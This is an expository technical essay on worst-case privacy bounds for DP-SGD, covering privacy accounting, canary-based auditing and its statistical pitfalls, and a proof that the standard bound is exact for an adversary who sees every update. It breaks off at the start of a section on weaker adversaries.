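# Worst-case privacy bounds for DP-SGD and the adversaries that deployments face

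## Differential privacy, DP-SGD and how its privacy is measured

Differential privacy requires that adding or removing any single record in the input of a randomised computation change the probabilities of the possible outputs only slightly. Anyone who sees the output therefore learns little about whether a given person's record was in the data. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) lists Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau among the adopters of differential privacy. Neural networks can memorise training records and leak them later, and the usual way to train them with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It modifies ordinary training by limiting each record's influence on every update and adding random noise to the update.

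Every DP-SGD run comes with a proof that bounds how much it can leak. The bound holds even against a powerful adversary who can, among other things, see every intermediate state of the model. Most people who might attack a deployed model can do much less, so a real adversary may cause less leakage than the proof allows. Measuring this gap requires an upper bound from the proof and a lower bound from an actual attack, which are found by different methods.

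### The guessing game

*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) presents the definition as a game. A crafter picks two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which differ in one record (by default, D′ has one more). A trainer chooses one at random, trains on it and gives the result to a distinguisher, who knows both datasets and guesses which one the trainer used. The crafter and the distinguisher together make up the adversary. Training is private to the extent that the adversary cannot do much better than chance, whatever pair the crafter picks.

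Formally, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, taken in either order, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means that the two possible outputs are harder to tell apart. The number δ is a small allowed failure probability, which practitioners usually set below one divided by the number of records. To see what this does to the distinguisher, write α for the false positive rate (guessing D′ when the trainer used D) and β for the false negative rate (the reverse mistake). The inequality then forces both

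α + e^ε · β ≥ 1 − δ and β + e^ε · α ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an adversary who accepts a false positive rate of 1 percent can detect the extra record at most 2.7 percent of the time. With ε = 8, that limit rises to 99.97 percent, which is hardly a guarantee. Values that large are not unusual. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results from 2021 and 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in which private training reached about 60 percent accuracy at ε ≈ 1 and needed an ε of about 8 to exceed 80 percent. Researchers therefore hope that the true leakage is smaller than the proven bound.

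The inequality in the definition must hold for every dataset, unusual or ordinary, regardless of what the adversary already knows. The adversary may know all the other records, or may even have written them.

Some authors instead define neighbouring datasets as those that differ by replacing one record with another. Modi and colleagues note that guarantees under the two definitions often imply each other, but only up to a constant factor, so ε values under different definitions cannot be compared directly.

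### Trade-off functions and the parameter μ

A single pair (ε, δ) is a coarse description. Two algorithms can satisfy the same pair and still differ in how well an adversary can do at, say, a false positive rate of 20 percent. The complete description is the trade-off function, the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach at each false positive rate. For two output distributions P and Q,

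T(P, Q)(α) = inf { β of a test : the test's false positive rate is at most α }.

A higher curve means more privacy. The highest possible curve is the line 1 − α, which an adversary gets by ignoring the output and guessing at random. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at each α is to compute how many times more likely the observed output is under Q than under P, and to answer "Q" when that ratio exceeds a threshold.

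One family of curves matters more than the rest here. Suppose the adversary sees one number and must decide whether it came from N(0, 1), the standard normal distribution, or from N(μ, 1), the same bell curve shifted by μ. The trade-off function of this problem is

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling its outputs on neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as this. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 an adversary can hold both error rates at 7 percent simultaneously, and they call that basically non-private.

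The conversion to the older parameters is exact. An algorithm is μ-Gaussian differentially private if and only if it is (ε, δ(ε))-differentially private for every ε ≥ 0, with

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At δ = 10⁻⁵, for instance, μ = 1 corresponds to ε ≈ 4.38. The formula predates the Gaussian framework. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) used exact calibration of this kind to reduce the noise variance by at least a third compared with the classical textbook rule, for the same guarantee.

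### One step of DP-SGD

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters to lower the loss, a measure of its errors on the training data. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each adjustment. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set out the private version of this process in essentially the form used today. In each step, the trainer does the following.

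1. Include every record in the batch independently with probability q. This is Poisson subsampling, and the size of the batch varies from step to step.
2. Compute the gradient for each record in the batch separately. If its length exceeds a threshold C, shrink it to length C; otherwise leave it alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
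4. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters against the resulting noisy average, by an amount that the learning rate sets.

Without clipping, one unusual record could contribute a gradient too large for a fixed amount of noise to hide. Clipping ensures that an extra record shifts the sum by a vector of length at most C, while the noise has standard deviation σC in every direction. If the adversary knew that the batch would include the record whenever the dataset did, the problem would reduce to telling N(0, 1) from N(1/σ, 1), so a single step would have μ = 1/σ.

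But the adversary does not know that. With probability 1 − q the record sat this step out and left no trace, so the real comparison is between N(0, 1) and a mixture that puts weight 1 − q on N(0, 1) and weight q on N(1/σ, 1). When q is small these are much harder to tell apart. This is an example of privacy amplification, a proved reduction in the bound that comes from keeping something secret, in this case who was in the batch. (Much real code shuffles the data into fixed batches instead, which calls for a different analysis.)

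### Adding up thousands of steps

A training run may take many thousands of steps, and each leaks a little information. Composition theorems bound the total. The simplest adds up the ε's and the δ's. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful, and Nasr and colleagues put the resulting ε for an accurate neural network at far above 10,000. For Gaussian guarantees, the rule is exact and the total grows much more slowly, because the squares of the μ's add. Two steps with μ₁ and μ₂ together have μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²), and T identical steps have √T times the μ of one step.

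Even so, a long run would give almost no privacy if the adversary knew which batches contained the record. Abadi and colleagues give an example with σ = 4, q = 0.01, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. If the record took part in every step, μ would be 100/4 = 25, and any adversary could detect it. With Poisson subsampling, the best general composition theorem of the time gave ε ≈ 9.34, and their own method gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run.

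That method, the moments accountant, began a decade of improvement in accounting, the computation of the upper bound for a whole run. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under the two datasets. It is random because the output is random, and the losses of successive steps add. Abadi and colleagues tracked the loss's exponential moments, which also add, and converted the totals to (ε, δ) with a tail inequality that loosens the bound. Rényi differential privacy (2017) turned this into a general framework with the same weakness. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, instead used the whole distribution of the loss. The distribution of a sum is a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform computes quickly. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*,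 then cut the running time for k identical steps from roughly k^1.5 to roughly √k, and computed upper and lower limits on the true ε that nearly coincide. In their comparison, Rényi accounting significantly overestimated ε, and an approximation that treats the whole run as Gaussian significantly underestimated it. Better numerical methods would now gain little for Poisson-subsampled DP-SGD, but numerical accounting is still spreading to other ways of forming batches. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) cut one such calculation from several hours to a few minutes.

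These accountants compute the leakage to one particular opponent, the standard adversary. This adversary sees every noisy update, knows all other records and may choose the worst possible gradient for the tested record at each step. Later work shows that the bound cannot be lowered for this adversary. The bound also holds for weaker adversaries because of a property called post-processing, which means that nothing computed from a private output, without going back to the data, can be less private than the output itself. A final model is a function of the noisy updates and the starting point, so the bound for the full sequence of updates also holds for the final model. Post-processing does not show how much hiding the intermediate updates improves privacy, so someone who publishes only the final model quotes the same ε as someone who publishes every checkpoint.

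### How an audit produces a lower bound

An audit runs the guessing game in practice to find a lower bound on the privacy loss, which can then be compared with the proven upper bound. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) explain in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* that a lower bound close to the upper bound means the mathematical analysis is tight, while a lower bound above the upper bound means there is an error in the proof or the code.

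The auditor first chooses a canary, which is something inserted deliberately so that its presence can be tested. It may be a training record, such as a mislabelled image (an input canary), or a gradient vector added directly to the gradient sum, even if no real record would produce it (a gradient canary). The auditor then trains the model many times with the canary and many times without it, using fresh randomness each time, and gives each run a score. With access only to the final model, the score is typically the loss on the canary, because a model tends to fit a record better after training on it. With access to the updates, the score can be the inner product of each noisy update with the canary's gradient. The auditor compares each score with a threshold to guess whether the canary was included, then counts the wrong guesses of each kind to get the observed false positive and false negative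 rates.

These are estimates from a finite number of runs, and the true rates could be worse for the attacker than they look. The standard correction is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. After x errors in n independent trials, the upper limit on the true error rate at 97.5 percent confidence is the 97.5th percentile of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution. Call the two upper limits a (false positives) and b (false negatives). Solving the inequalities of the guessing game for ε then gives, with 95 percent confidence,

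ε ≥ max { ln((1 − δ − a)/b), ln((1 − δ − b)/a), 0 }.

The correction can greatly lower the estimate of ε. Suppose the attack flags 11 of 1,000 models that contain the canary and 1 of 1,000 that do not. The raw rates suggest an ε of ln 11, or about 2.4, but after the correction the certified lower bound is zero. Modi and colleagues work out this case in their appendix on reporting. The bound stays at zero until the number of runs is on the order of a million.

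The number of trials also limits the ε that an audit can certify. If an attack makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials, the upper limit on each error rate is still 0.37 percent, and the formula gives ln(0.9963/0.00368) ≈ 5.60. No attack can certify more than that from 1,000 trials, as Nasr and colleagues pointed out in 2021. This maximum rises only with the logarithm of the number of trials, so by the same arithmetic, certifying an ε of 8 would take about 11,000 trials without an error. Nasr and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 trials, on small image and shopping datasets, took 3,000 hours of GPU time. When an audit finds ε = 3 for a model with a proved bound of 10, the gap may therefore reflect too few runs rather than a model that is safer than the proof implies.

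To save compute, auditors have moved towards designs that need only one training run. Steinke and colleagues take many canaries, flip a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data, and count how many of the flips the attack guesses correctly. The guesses all depend on the same model, so they are not independent and Clopper–Pearson does not apply. The statistical methods that replaced it were loose at first. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that their lower bounds fell short of the upper bound even for the plain Gaussian mechanism, where the upper bound is known to be exact and the gap must therefore come from the audit. The paper closes that gap by modelling how the auditor selects the most confident guesses. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) obtains tighter bounds by using the attack's numerical scores, whose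 normalised sum is approximately Gaussian, instead of reducing them to yes-or-no guesses as earlier methods did.

### Two shortcuts that can inflate the lower bound

Many published audits of DP-SGD report lower bounds close to the upper bound. Modi and colleagues show that several of the best-known figures depend on one or both of two statistical conveniences.

The first concerns the threshold, which the formula above assumes the auditor fixed before looking at the scores. In practice, many auditors try all thresholds on the same scores and report the largest ε. The interval at each threshold has a small chance of being wrong, and taking the maximum favours thresholds where chance made the attack look stronger. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, called a bound obtained this way "technically not valid", but followed the practice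 because it had become common. Their choice was partly defensible, because if the scores come from two shifted Gaussians, every threshold yields the same μ in the long run. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, reply that this is true of the underlying distributions, but a finite sample has random fluctuations, which taking the maximum selects for.

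Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed the results of earlier audits and found that uncorrected bounds exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times as often as their stated confidence level permits. Valid methods gave lower bounds that were between 5 and 93 percent smaller, a range too wide for old figures to be corrected by a standard percentage reduction.

The auditor can correct this by choosing the threshold on one set of runs and computing the bound on another, or by setting m candidate thresholds in advance and dividing the allowed error probability by m (the Bonferroni correction). The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all thresholds at once, but its margin is equally wide everywhere and is much larger than the very low false positive rates. All three methods reduce precision. In the experiments of Modi and colleagues, the Bonferroni correction often reduced the lower bound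 to almost nothing. Using separate runs preserved some of the bound, though the tightness of the estimates often worsened by a factor of 3 to 10.

The other convenience gets round the ceiling. Instead of putting the error limits a and b into the formula for ε, the auditor assumes that the algorithm's trade-off function is one of the Gaussian curves, works out which one,

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − Φ⁻¹(b),

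and converts that μ to ε. Nasr and colleagues introduced this in 2023, and the saving is enormous: in their test a tight estimate took 1,000 observations, where the direct formula needed 100 million. The reason is that a guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁵ concerns very rare events. At a moderate false positive rate of 23 percent, the best possible attack on a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 1 shows up in the direct formula as an ε of about 0.3, even after infinitely many trials. The Gaussian curve lets the auditor infer the rare events from the common ones.

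The Gaussian estimate is reliable only if the assumed curve is right. For the 1,000 flawless trials, the direct formula certifies an ε of at least 5.60, while the Gaussian route gives μ ≥ 5.36, which converts to an ε of about 36 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Both use the same data, so the difference comes entirely from the Gaussian assumption. That assumption is false for an algorithm that outputs whether the record is present and is correct three times out of four. The algorithm's true ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Both of its error rates are 25 percent, which matches a Gaussian curve with μ ≈ 1.35 and converts to an ε of about 6.2.

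DP-SGD is much closer to Gaussian than that. When the canary enters every batch and the auditor sees every update, the scores are exactly Gaussian and the extrapolation is sound. That was the main setting of the 2023 audit, which measured single steps and then composed them. With subsampling, the scores are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the audit used numerically computed curves for that case.

Modi and colleagues prove that the match can fail in the two situations that matter most for realistic audits. One is Poisson subsampling. Suppose a dataset holds a single number, 0 or 1, and the algorithm includes it with probability one half and adds standard Gaussian noise. The adversary must tell N(0, 1) from an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(1, 1). For very negative outputs, the likelihood ratio of the mixture to N(0, 1) levels off at one half, whereas for any two shifted Gaussians it falls to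 zero, so no value of μ fits. A threshold at 0.5 gives an estimate of μ = 0.5, and a threshold at 3 gives about 0.75. An auditor who keeps the best threshold will tend towards the end of the curve where the attack looks strongest.

The other situation is the hidden state, in which the adversary sees only the final model. Their example has two stages. The first draws a random number and keeps it secret; the second adds the record's value to fresh noise only if that number was positive. An adversary who sees only the final output faces the same mixture as before. A central limit theorem that auditors sometimes cite does not cover an audit of the final model alone. It applies to an observer who sees the output of every step, for whom the composition of many small private steps approaches a Gaussian curve.

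Modi and colleagues nevertheless use both shortcuts for their headline numbers and give the corrected ones in an appendix. Because they are proposing a defence, an inflated lower bound makes their defence look weaker. In an audit that concludes the attack nearly reaches the proved bound, the same inflation favours the conclusion.

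## Why the standard bound cannot be improved for the standard adversary

For the standard adversary, we can calculate directly how much DP-SGD leaks, without relying on audits, which are laborious and whose statistics are easy to get wrong. We can write down a pair of neighbouring datasets, work out the best possible attack on it, and calculate how often that attack errs. Its error rates equal those the accountant permits, so no analysis can prove a smaller ε.

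Nasr and colleagues came to the same conclusion in 2021, from an audit whose lower bound met the proved upper bound. They argued that better accounting could no longer lower the ε of a given run, and that any further improvement would need new assumptions. How far that is right depends on what "tight" means, because people use the word for three different claims:

- The bound is exact for the full list of noisy updates. For some pair of neighbouring datasets, an adversary who sees every update can do as well as ε permits.
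- The bound is exact for the final model. For some pair, an adversary who sees only the trained model can do just as well.
- The bound is exact for a given dataset. An adversary can do that well against the medical records or photographs that the trainer is actually using.

The calculation proves that the bound cannot be improved when the adversary sees the full list of updates. It does not settle whether the bound can be improved when the adversary sees only the final model. For a given dataset, the bound often can be improved.

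### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises.

1. A privacy guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every test that an adversary might run.
2. Ordinary accounting treats every noisy update as part of the output.
3. For some pair, the updates reduce to T independent numbers. Without the tested record, each comes from N(0, σ²). With it, each comes from the mixture (1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(1, σ²). No other pair is easier to tell apart.
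4. Numerical accountants compute almost exactly how well an adversary can tell these two cases apart.

If all four hold, the accountant's ε is the true ε, up to a small numerical error.

Premise 1 is the definition of differential privacy, and Zhu, Dong and Wang (2021) stress in *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* that every equivalent form of the definition keeps this requirement. A single pair of neighbouring datasets that violates a claimed ε is enough to refute it, even if nobody would ever collect such data.

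Theorists made the choice in premise 2 because they had no better option, not because they thought publishing the intermediate models was a good idea. As Nasr and colleagues explain, the only known way to analyse DP-SGD for general neural networks was to add up the leakage from each step, as if the adversary had seen the result of every step.

Premise 3 needs a longer explanation. Suppose the adversary knows every record except the tested one. The updates reveal the model at each step, so the adversary can compute the other records' clipped gradients and subtract the ones in the batch from the noisy sum. This leaves either noise alone or noise plus the tested record's gradient. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) describes this subtraction in detail. The adversary can also compute the direction of the tested record's gradient.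 Because the noise is independent in every direction, only the component along that gradient carries information about whether the record was in the batch, so the adversary can reduce an update with millions of coordinates to one number. Divided by the clipping threshold C, that number comes from N(0, σ²) if the record was not in the batch. If the record was in the batch, which happens with probability q, and its gradient has the full length C, the number comes from N(1, σ²).

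An adversary who knows all the other records still does not know which of them joined a particular batch. Ertan and van Dijk give the adversary the sum of the other gradients, but concede that a real adversary would not have it. The argument does not need this assumption, because premise 1 leaves the choice of datasets free. Take the loss −⟨w, x⟩, the negative inner product of the parameters w and the record x. Its gradient with respect to w is −x, whatever the parameters are. Let D contain only zero vectors, and let D′ contain one more vector, of length C. All the other gradients are then zero, so the adversary has nothing to subtract.

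For this pair the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best attack. The adversary multiplies the likelihood ratios of the T observed numbers x₁, …, x_T,

L = ∏ₜ [1 − q + q · exp((2xₜ − 1)/(2σ²))],

and guesses that the record was present when L exceeds a threshold.

Zhu and colleagues showed that no other pair of datasets is worse. Their proof uses a dominating pair, which is a pair of distributions at least as easy to tell apart, at every ε, as the algorithm's outputs on any neighbouring datasets. They proved that if one pair dominates the first step and another dominates the second, then the product of the two dominates both steps together, even when the second step depends on the outcome of the first (as it does in training, where each gradient depends on the current model). They also proved that Poisson subsampling turns a dominating pair into a mixture of the kind in premise 3. Applied to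 the Gaussian noise of DP-SGD, the two theorems give exactly the T numbers above, so the upper bound uses the same pair of distributions as the attack. *A Randomized Approach for Tight Privacy Accounting* (2023) notes that this method of bounding composition cannot be improved in general, and that it is tight even when the steps do not depend on one another.

Only the arithmetic in premise 4 remains. *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues, 2020) computed strict lower and upper limits on ε and δ for the subsampled mixture. Gopi and colleagues' accountant lets the user choose the permitted error in ε, which they set to 0.1 in one DP-SGD case study.

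### A run of 100 steps

Suppose, for example, that the trainer uses the entire dataset at every step (q = 1), takes 100 steps, and sets σ = 10. The adversary gets 100 numbers, either all drawn from N(0, 100) or all drawn from N(1, 100), where 100 is the variance. Any one of them is nearly useless, since the shift is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Their sum is more informative. It has a standard deviation of 100 in both cases and a mean of 0 or 100, so the problem is the Gaussian one with μ = √100/10 = 1.

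The best attack compares the sum with a threshold, which the adversary sets at 233 to keep the false positive rate at 1 percent. When the record is present, the sum exceeds 233 with probability Φ(−1.33), or about 9 percent. Random guessing at the same false positive rate would detect the record 1 percent of the time.

At δ = 10⁻⁵ the same run has ε ≈ 4.38. That figure alone would allow a detection rate of about 80 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate, nearly nine times what the best attack achieves. Even so, a better proof could not lower ε to 4 at the same δ. The sum exceeds 450 with probability 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ with the record and 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ without it. If ε were 4, the definition would require the first probability to be at most e⁴ × (3.4 × 10⁻⁶) + 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.96 × 10⁻⁴, but 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ is larger.

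Sums above 488 determine the bound of 4.38, and they occur about once in 19,000 runs with the record and once in 1.9 million runs without it. A person may reasonably care more about the 9 percent than about such rare events. In that case, the trade-off function is the right thing to report, and it is also exact here.

### Where slack could remain

Not every published ε comes from an exact accountant. Many come from Rényi accounting, with its lossy conversion at the end. For the 100-step run, the standard conversion gives

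ε = μ²/2 + μ√(2 ln(1/δ)) ≈ 5.30,

about a fifth above the true value. A trainer who relied on this formula and wanted a reported ε of 4.38 would have to raise σ from 10 to about 11.9. This is real slack, and switching accountants removes it at no cost in accuracy.

Better conversion formulas narrow the difference, but Zhu and colleagues show that none can eliminate it in general. They compare a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 to randomised response, which gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question about 73 percent of the time and the false answer otherwise. Both satisfy the same Rényi bound, but at δ = 0.3 the Gaussian mechanism has an ε of 0.277 and randomised response has an ε of 0.471. A conversion that uses only the Rényi bound must give an ε that is valid for both, so it overstates the ε of the Gaussian mechanism.

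Accounting mistakes can also push a reported ε below the true one, which is easy to mistake for a better bound. Under subsampling, adding a record and removing one give different privacy curves. A guarantee has to cover both, so an accountant should compute both and take the larger δ at each ε. Zhu and colleagues point out that earlier work using a single mixture pair proved guarantees only for removal. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related error in some accountants, which find the worst pair of datasets for a single step and assume it is also the worst pair for the whole run. This is not true in general. The paper also reports realistic settings where Poisson subsampling gives ε ≈ 1 while drawing fixed-size batches without replacement gives ε > 10. The exactness in premise 3 holds for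 Poisson subsampling with records added or removed, and cannot be assumed for other ways of forming batches.

The definition of neighbouring datasets matters almost as much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes a "zero-out" definition, alongside add/remove and replacement, that swaps the record for a special blank. Adding, removing or blanking a record moves the gradient sum by at most C, but replacing it can move the sum by 2C if the new record's gradient points the opposite way. In the 100-step run, replacement gives μ = 2 and raises ε from 4.38 to about 10.0.

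That is more than double, although a replacement is only one removal and one addition. The usual rule that replacement doubles ε holds if δ also increases. *Beyond Membership* (2025) shows that at a fixed δ the ratio can exceed two, especially when ε is large. The paper's audits extracted more leakage than the add/remove guarantee permits, but the results were consistent with the replacement guarantee. An auditor who tested replacements and compared the result with an add/remove bound might wrongly conclude that the code was broken. Switching from the replacement definition to the add/remove one also does not make anyone's data safer.

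A neural network trained on real data can leak as much about a record as the worst pair does, even though that pair uses the loss −⟨w, x⟩ and a dataset of zeros, which nobody would use to train a useful model. If a record's gradient is at least C long whenever the record is drawn, clipping brings it to exactly C, and an adversary who can subtract the other gradients gets the full leakage. The gradient's direction may change at every step, because the adversary can recompute it each time. The lower the trainer sets C, the more records meet the length condition. A record that the model never learns to fit may meet it throughout training, and an auditor can guarantee it by inserting a gradient canary.

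Most records are less exposed, because their gradients tend to shrink as the model learns them. If a record's gradient had length C/2 at each of the 100 steps, an adversary would face μ = 0.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 2.0. In this sense, the bound can be loose for a given dataset. The trainer still cannot report 2.0 as the algorithm's guarantee, because it would be false for other records that the dataset might have contained, and because the figure itself depends on the private data.

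### Three ways to obtain a smaller ε

The standard bound is exact for this algorithm, adversary and range of datasets, so a smaller bound requires changing at least one of the three.

The most obvious way to get a smaller bound is to change the algorithm. Adding more noise or taking fewer steps works, but usually reduces accuracy. Ertan and van Dijk suggest changing clipping and aggregation, or reducing the dimension of the updates before adding noise, and they cite work in which randomly partitioning the model and the data gives a provable improvement. A changed algorithm has its own worst pair, so it needs a new exact bound.

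Restricting the adversary leaves the algorithm unchanged. Nasr and colleagues distinguish two sources of the adversary's power. Some of it comes from the definition of differential privacy, which has to hold for every dataset, including pathological ones. Dropping that requirement gives a different and weaker guarantee. Other powers, such as seeing the intermediate models or choosing gradients directly instead of supplying records, come only from the method of proof. A better bound proved without these powers would still give full differential privacy for an algorithm that outputs only the final model. I expect this kind of improvement would help practitioners most, since they would only have to keep the checkpoints private.

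Restricting the data or the loss rules out the worst pair directly. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, theorists can analyse the final model without analysing every training step. A looser alternative requires privacy only with high probability over the datasets likely to occur. Ertan and van Dijk mention this as a direction for research, along with instance-based definitions that measure the privacy of particular data.

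### A minimum amount of noise for one epoch

Privacy accountants compute ε from σ. Ertan and van Dijk instead ask how small σ can be before the standard adversary gains a substantial advantage. Their main theorem concerns a single epoch of shuffled training, in which the trainer permutes the data and divides it into M batches, so each record is used in exactly one step.

They measure privacy by κ, the greatest distance between the trade-off function and the random-guessing line 1 − α. For a test with false positive rate α and false negative rate β, that distance is (1 − α − β)/√2. Perfect privacy gives κ = 0, and no privacy at all gives 1/√2, or about 0.71. The theorem states that at least one of these two inequalities must hold:

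σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

The proof needs only one simple attack. The adversary does the subtraction described earlier and divides by σ, which leaves M numbers. All of them are standard normal if the record is absent, but if it is present, one of them, in an unknown position, has mean 1/σ. The adversary guesses that the record was present if the largest number exceeds 1/σ.

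The shifted number is symmetric around the threshold 1/σ, so it falls below the threshold half the time, and the false negative rate is at most one half. A false positive requires one of M ordinary normal numbers to exceed 1/σ. The largest of these is typically around √(2 ln M), which is below the threshold if σ is less than 1/√(2 ln M). In that case, by a standard bound on the normal tail, the false positive rate is at most 1/√(4π ln M). Substituting both error rates into the formula for the distance gives the theorem, apart from a correction of order 1/M that the theorem's statement omits. The test is not the best one available, so the true κ can only be larger.

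For ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.3 million images, and a batch size of 256, an epoch has about 5,000 steps and the threshold is σ ≈ 0.24. When σ is below this threshold, κ is at least 0.32, so the adversary has a test whose two error rates add up to no more than about 0.55, compared with 1 for guessing. Even for LAION-5B, with 5.8 billion pairs of images and text, the threshold falls only to 0.17. Halving the ImageNet-1k threshold would require raising M to the fourth power, from 5,000 steps to about 600 trillion.

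The result extends to Poisson subsampling with a smaller constant. When q = 1/M, the record has a chance of about 1/e of never being drawn in the epoch, in which case the updates don't depend on it. Otherwise the adversary does at least as well as under shuffling. The lower limit on κ is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. This limit also holds for longer training, since the adversary can ignore every epoch after the first.

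In the usual parameters, the theorem is rather weak. It implies that ε is at least about 1 for a shuffled run below the threshold and at least about 0.6 for a Poisson-subsampled run. The actual values are far higher. Ertan and van Dijk used an existing numerical accountant for shuffled batches to compute ε for runs exactly at the threshold. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, where the threshold is 0.29, ε is at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219 after 25. The theorem's bound is much lower because it is based on an attack with moderate error rates, while ε at a small δ depends on rare and very revealing outputs. The difference in the 100-step run has the same cause. At this noise level, an adversary who is told which batch would contain the record gains almost nothing, since the upper bound for that stronger adversary is within 0.01 of the lower bound for shuffling.

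The threshold is necessary for good privacy but far from sufficient. Every configuration tested at the threshold had an ε above 11. The threshold is also well below the noise used in ordinary private training, such as σ = 0.8 in the case study of Gopi and colleagues and σ = 4 in the example from Abadi and colleagues. A trainer who aims for a single-digit ε will normally exceed the threshold even without knowing about it.

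### What the noise costs in accuracy

Ertan and van Dijk argue that even the noise at the threshold severely reduces accuracy, and they trained a range of networks to show it. The table gives some of their results for shuffled batches after 25 epochs. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and AG News contains news articles on four topics. The last column gives the lower bound on ε.

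| Data and network | Batch size | σ | Accuracy without noise (%) | Accuracy with noise (%) | ε at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 128 | 0.29 | 82.2 | 43.4 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1,024 | 0.36 | 77.9 | 67.0 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5 | 48.3 | 107 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 128 | 0.29 | 48.4 | 9.9 | 219 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 512 | 0.27 | 97.4 | 93.2 | 263 |
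| AG News, large Transformer | 128 | 0.27 | 91.4 | 82.6 | 250 |
| AG News, medium Transformer | 1,024 | 0.32 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 185 |

Some of the losses are large. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, noise and clipping cut accuracy almost by half, yet the resulting privacy guarantee is meaningless. A meaningful guarantee needs more noise, so one could read the table as an optimistic estimate of the accuracy lost to privacy.

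The way they tuned the networks makes that reading doubtful. For each number of epochs, they searched for the best optimiser settings without noise and kept those settings for the private runs, choosing only the clipping threshold with noise present. A learning rate that works well on clean gradients can be much too high for noisy ones, and several results look like unstable training. On AG News with batches of 256, the large Transformer reached 76 percent after one epoch, 27 percent after ten (close to chance for four topics) and 76 percent again after 25. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the largest vision model fell from 36.5 percent after ten epochs to 9.8 percent after 25, which is chance level. Accuracy would probably not swing like this if σ alone limited it.

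Batch size also affects how hard training will be, so the noise multiplier σ alone is a poor guide. On CIFAR-10, increasing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 raised σ from 0.29 to 0.36, yet accuracy with noise rose from 43 to 67 percent. The trainer divides the noise by the batch size, so the average gradient in the larger batches carried less than a sixth as much noise.

Results from other groups also support this. The private CIFAR-10 results mentioned earlier, with ε between about 1 and 8, combined far stronger guarantees with accuracy similar to or better than that of any private result in the table's CIFAR-10 rows. The comparison is loose because the training set-ups differed. Worst-case privacy clearly does reduce accuracy, but much of the loss in the table's experiments probably comes from settings chosen for noiseless training. The theorem would still hold if better tuning recovered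 most of that loss.

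## Experiments that give the adversary one power at a time

The exact bound for DP-SGD assumes an adversary who sees every noisy update and can freely choose the gradient and the dataset, so it cannot show how much each of these powers matters on its own. To measure this, researchers have built attackers with only some of the powers and tested how much each attacker can detect.

In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea tested one kind of attacker, who plants up to eight copies of a record in the training data and inspects the finished model. They trained small models on clothing, vehicle and shopping data, and most of their lower bounds came within a factor of about 12 of the proved ε. Better accounting had already cut the upper bound more than a thousandfold, but they concluded from the remaining gap that no further gain of that size was possible.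 In 2021, Nasr and colleagues argued that any smaller ε would need new assumptions. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues remain useful even with an exact calculation available, because they tested the adversary's powers in order, from the weakest realistic attacker to the strongest the definition allows.

### Six adversaries

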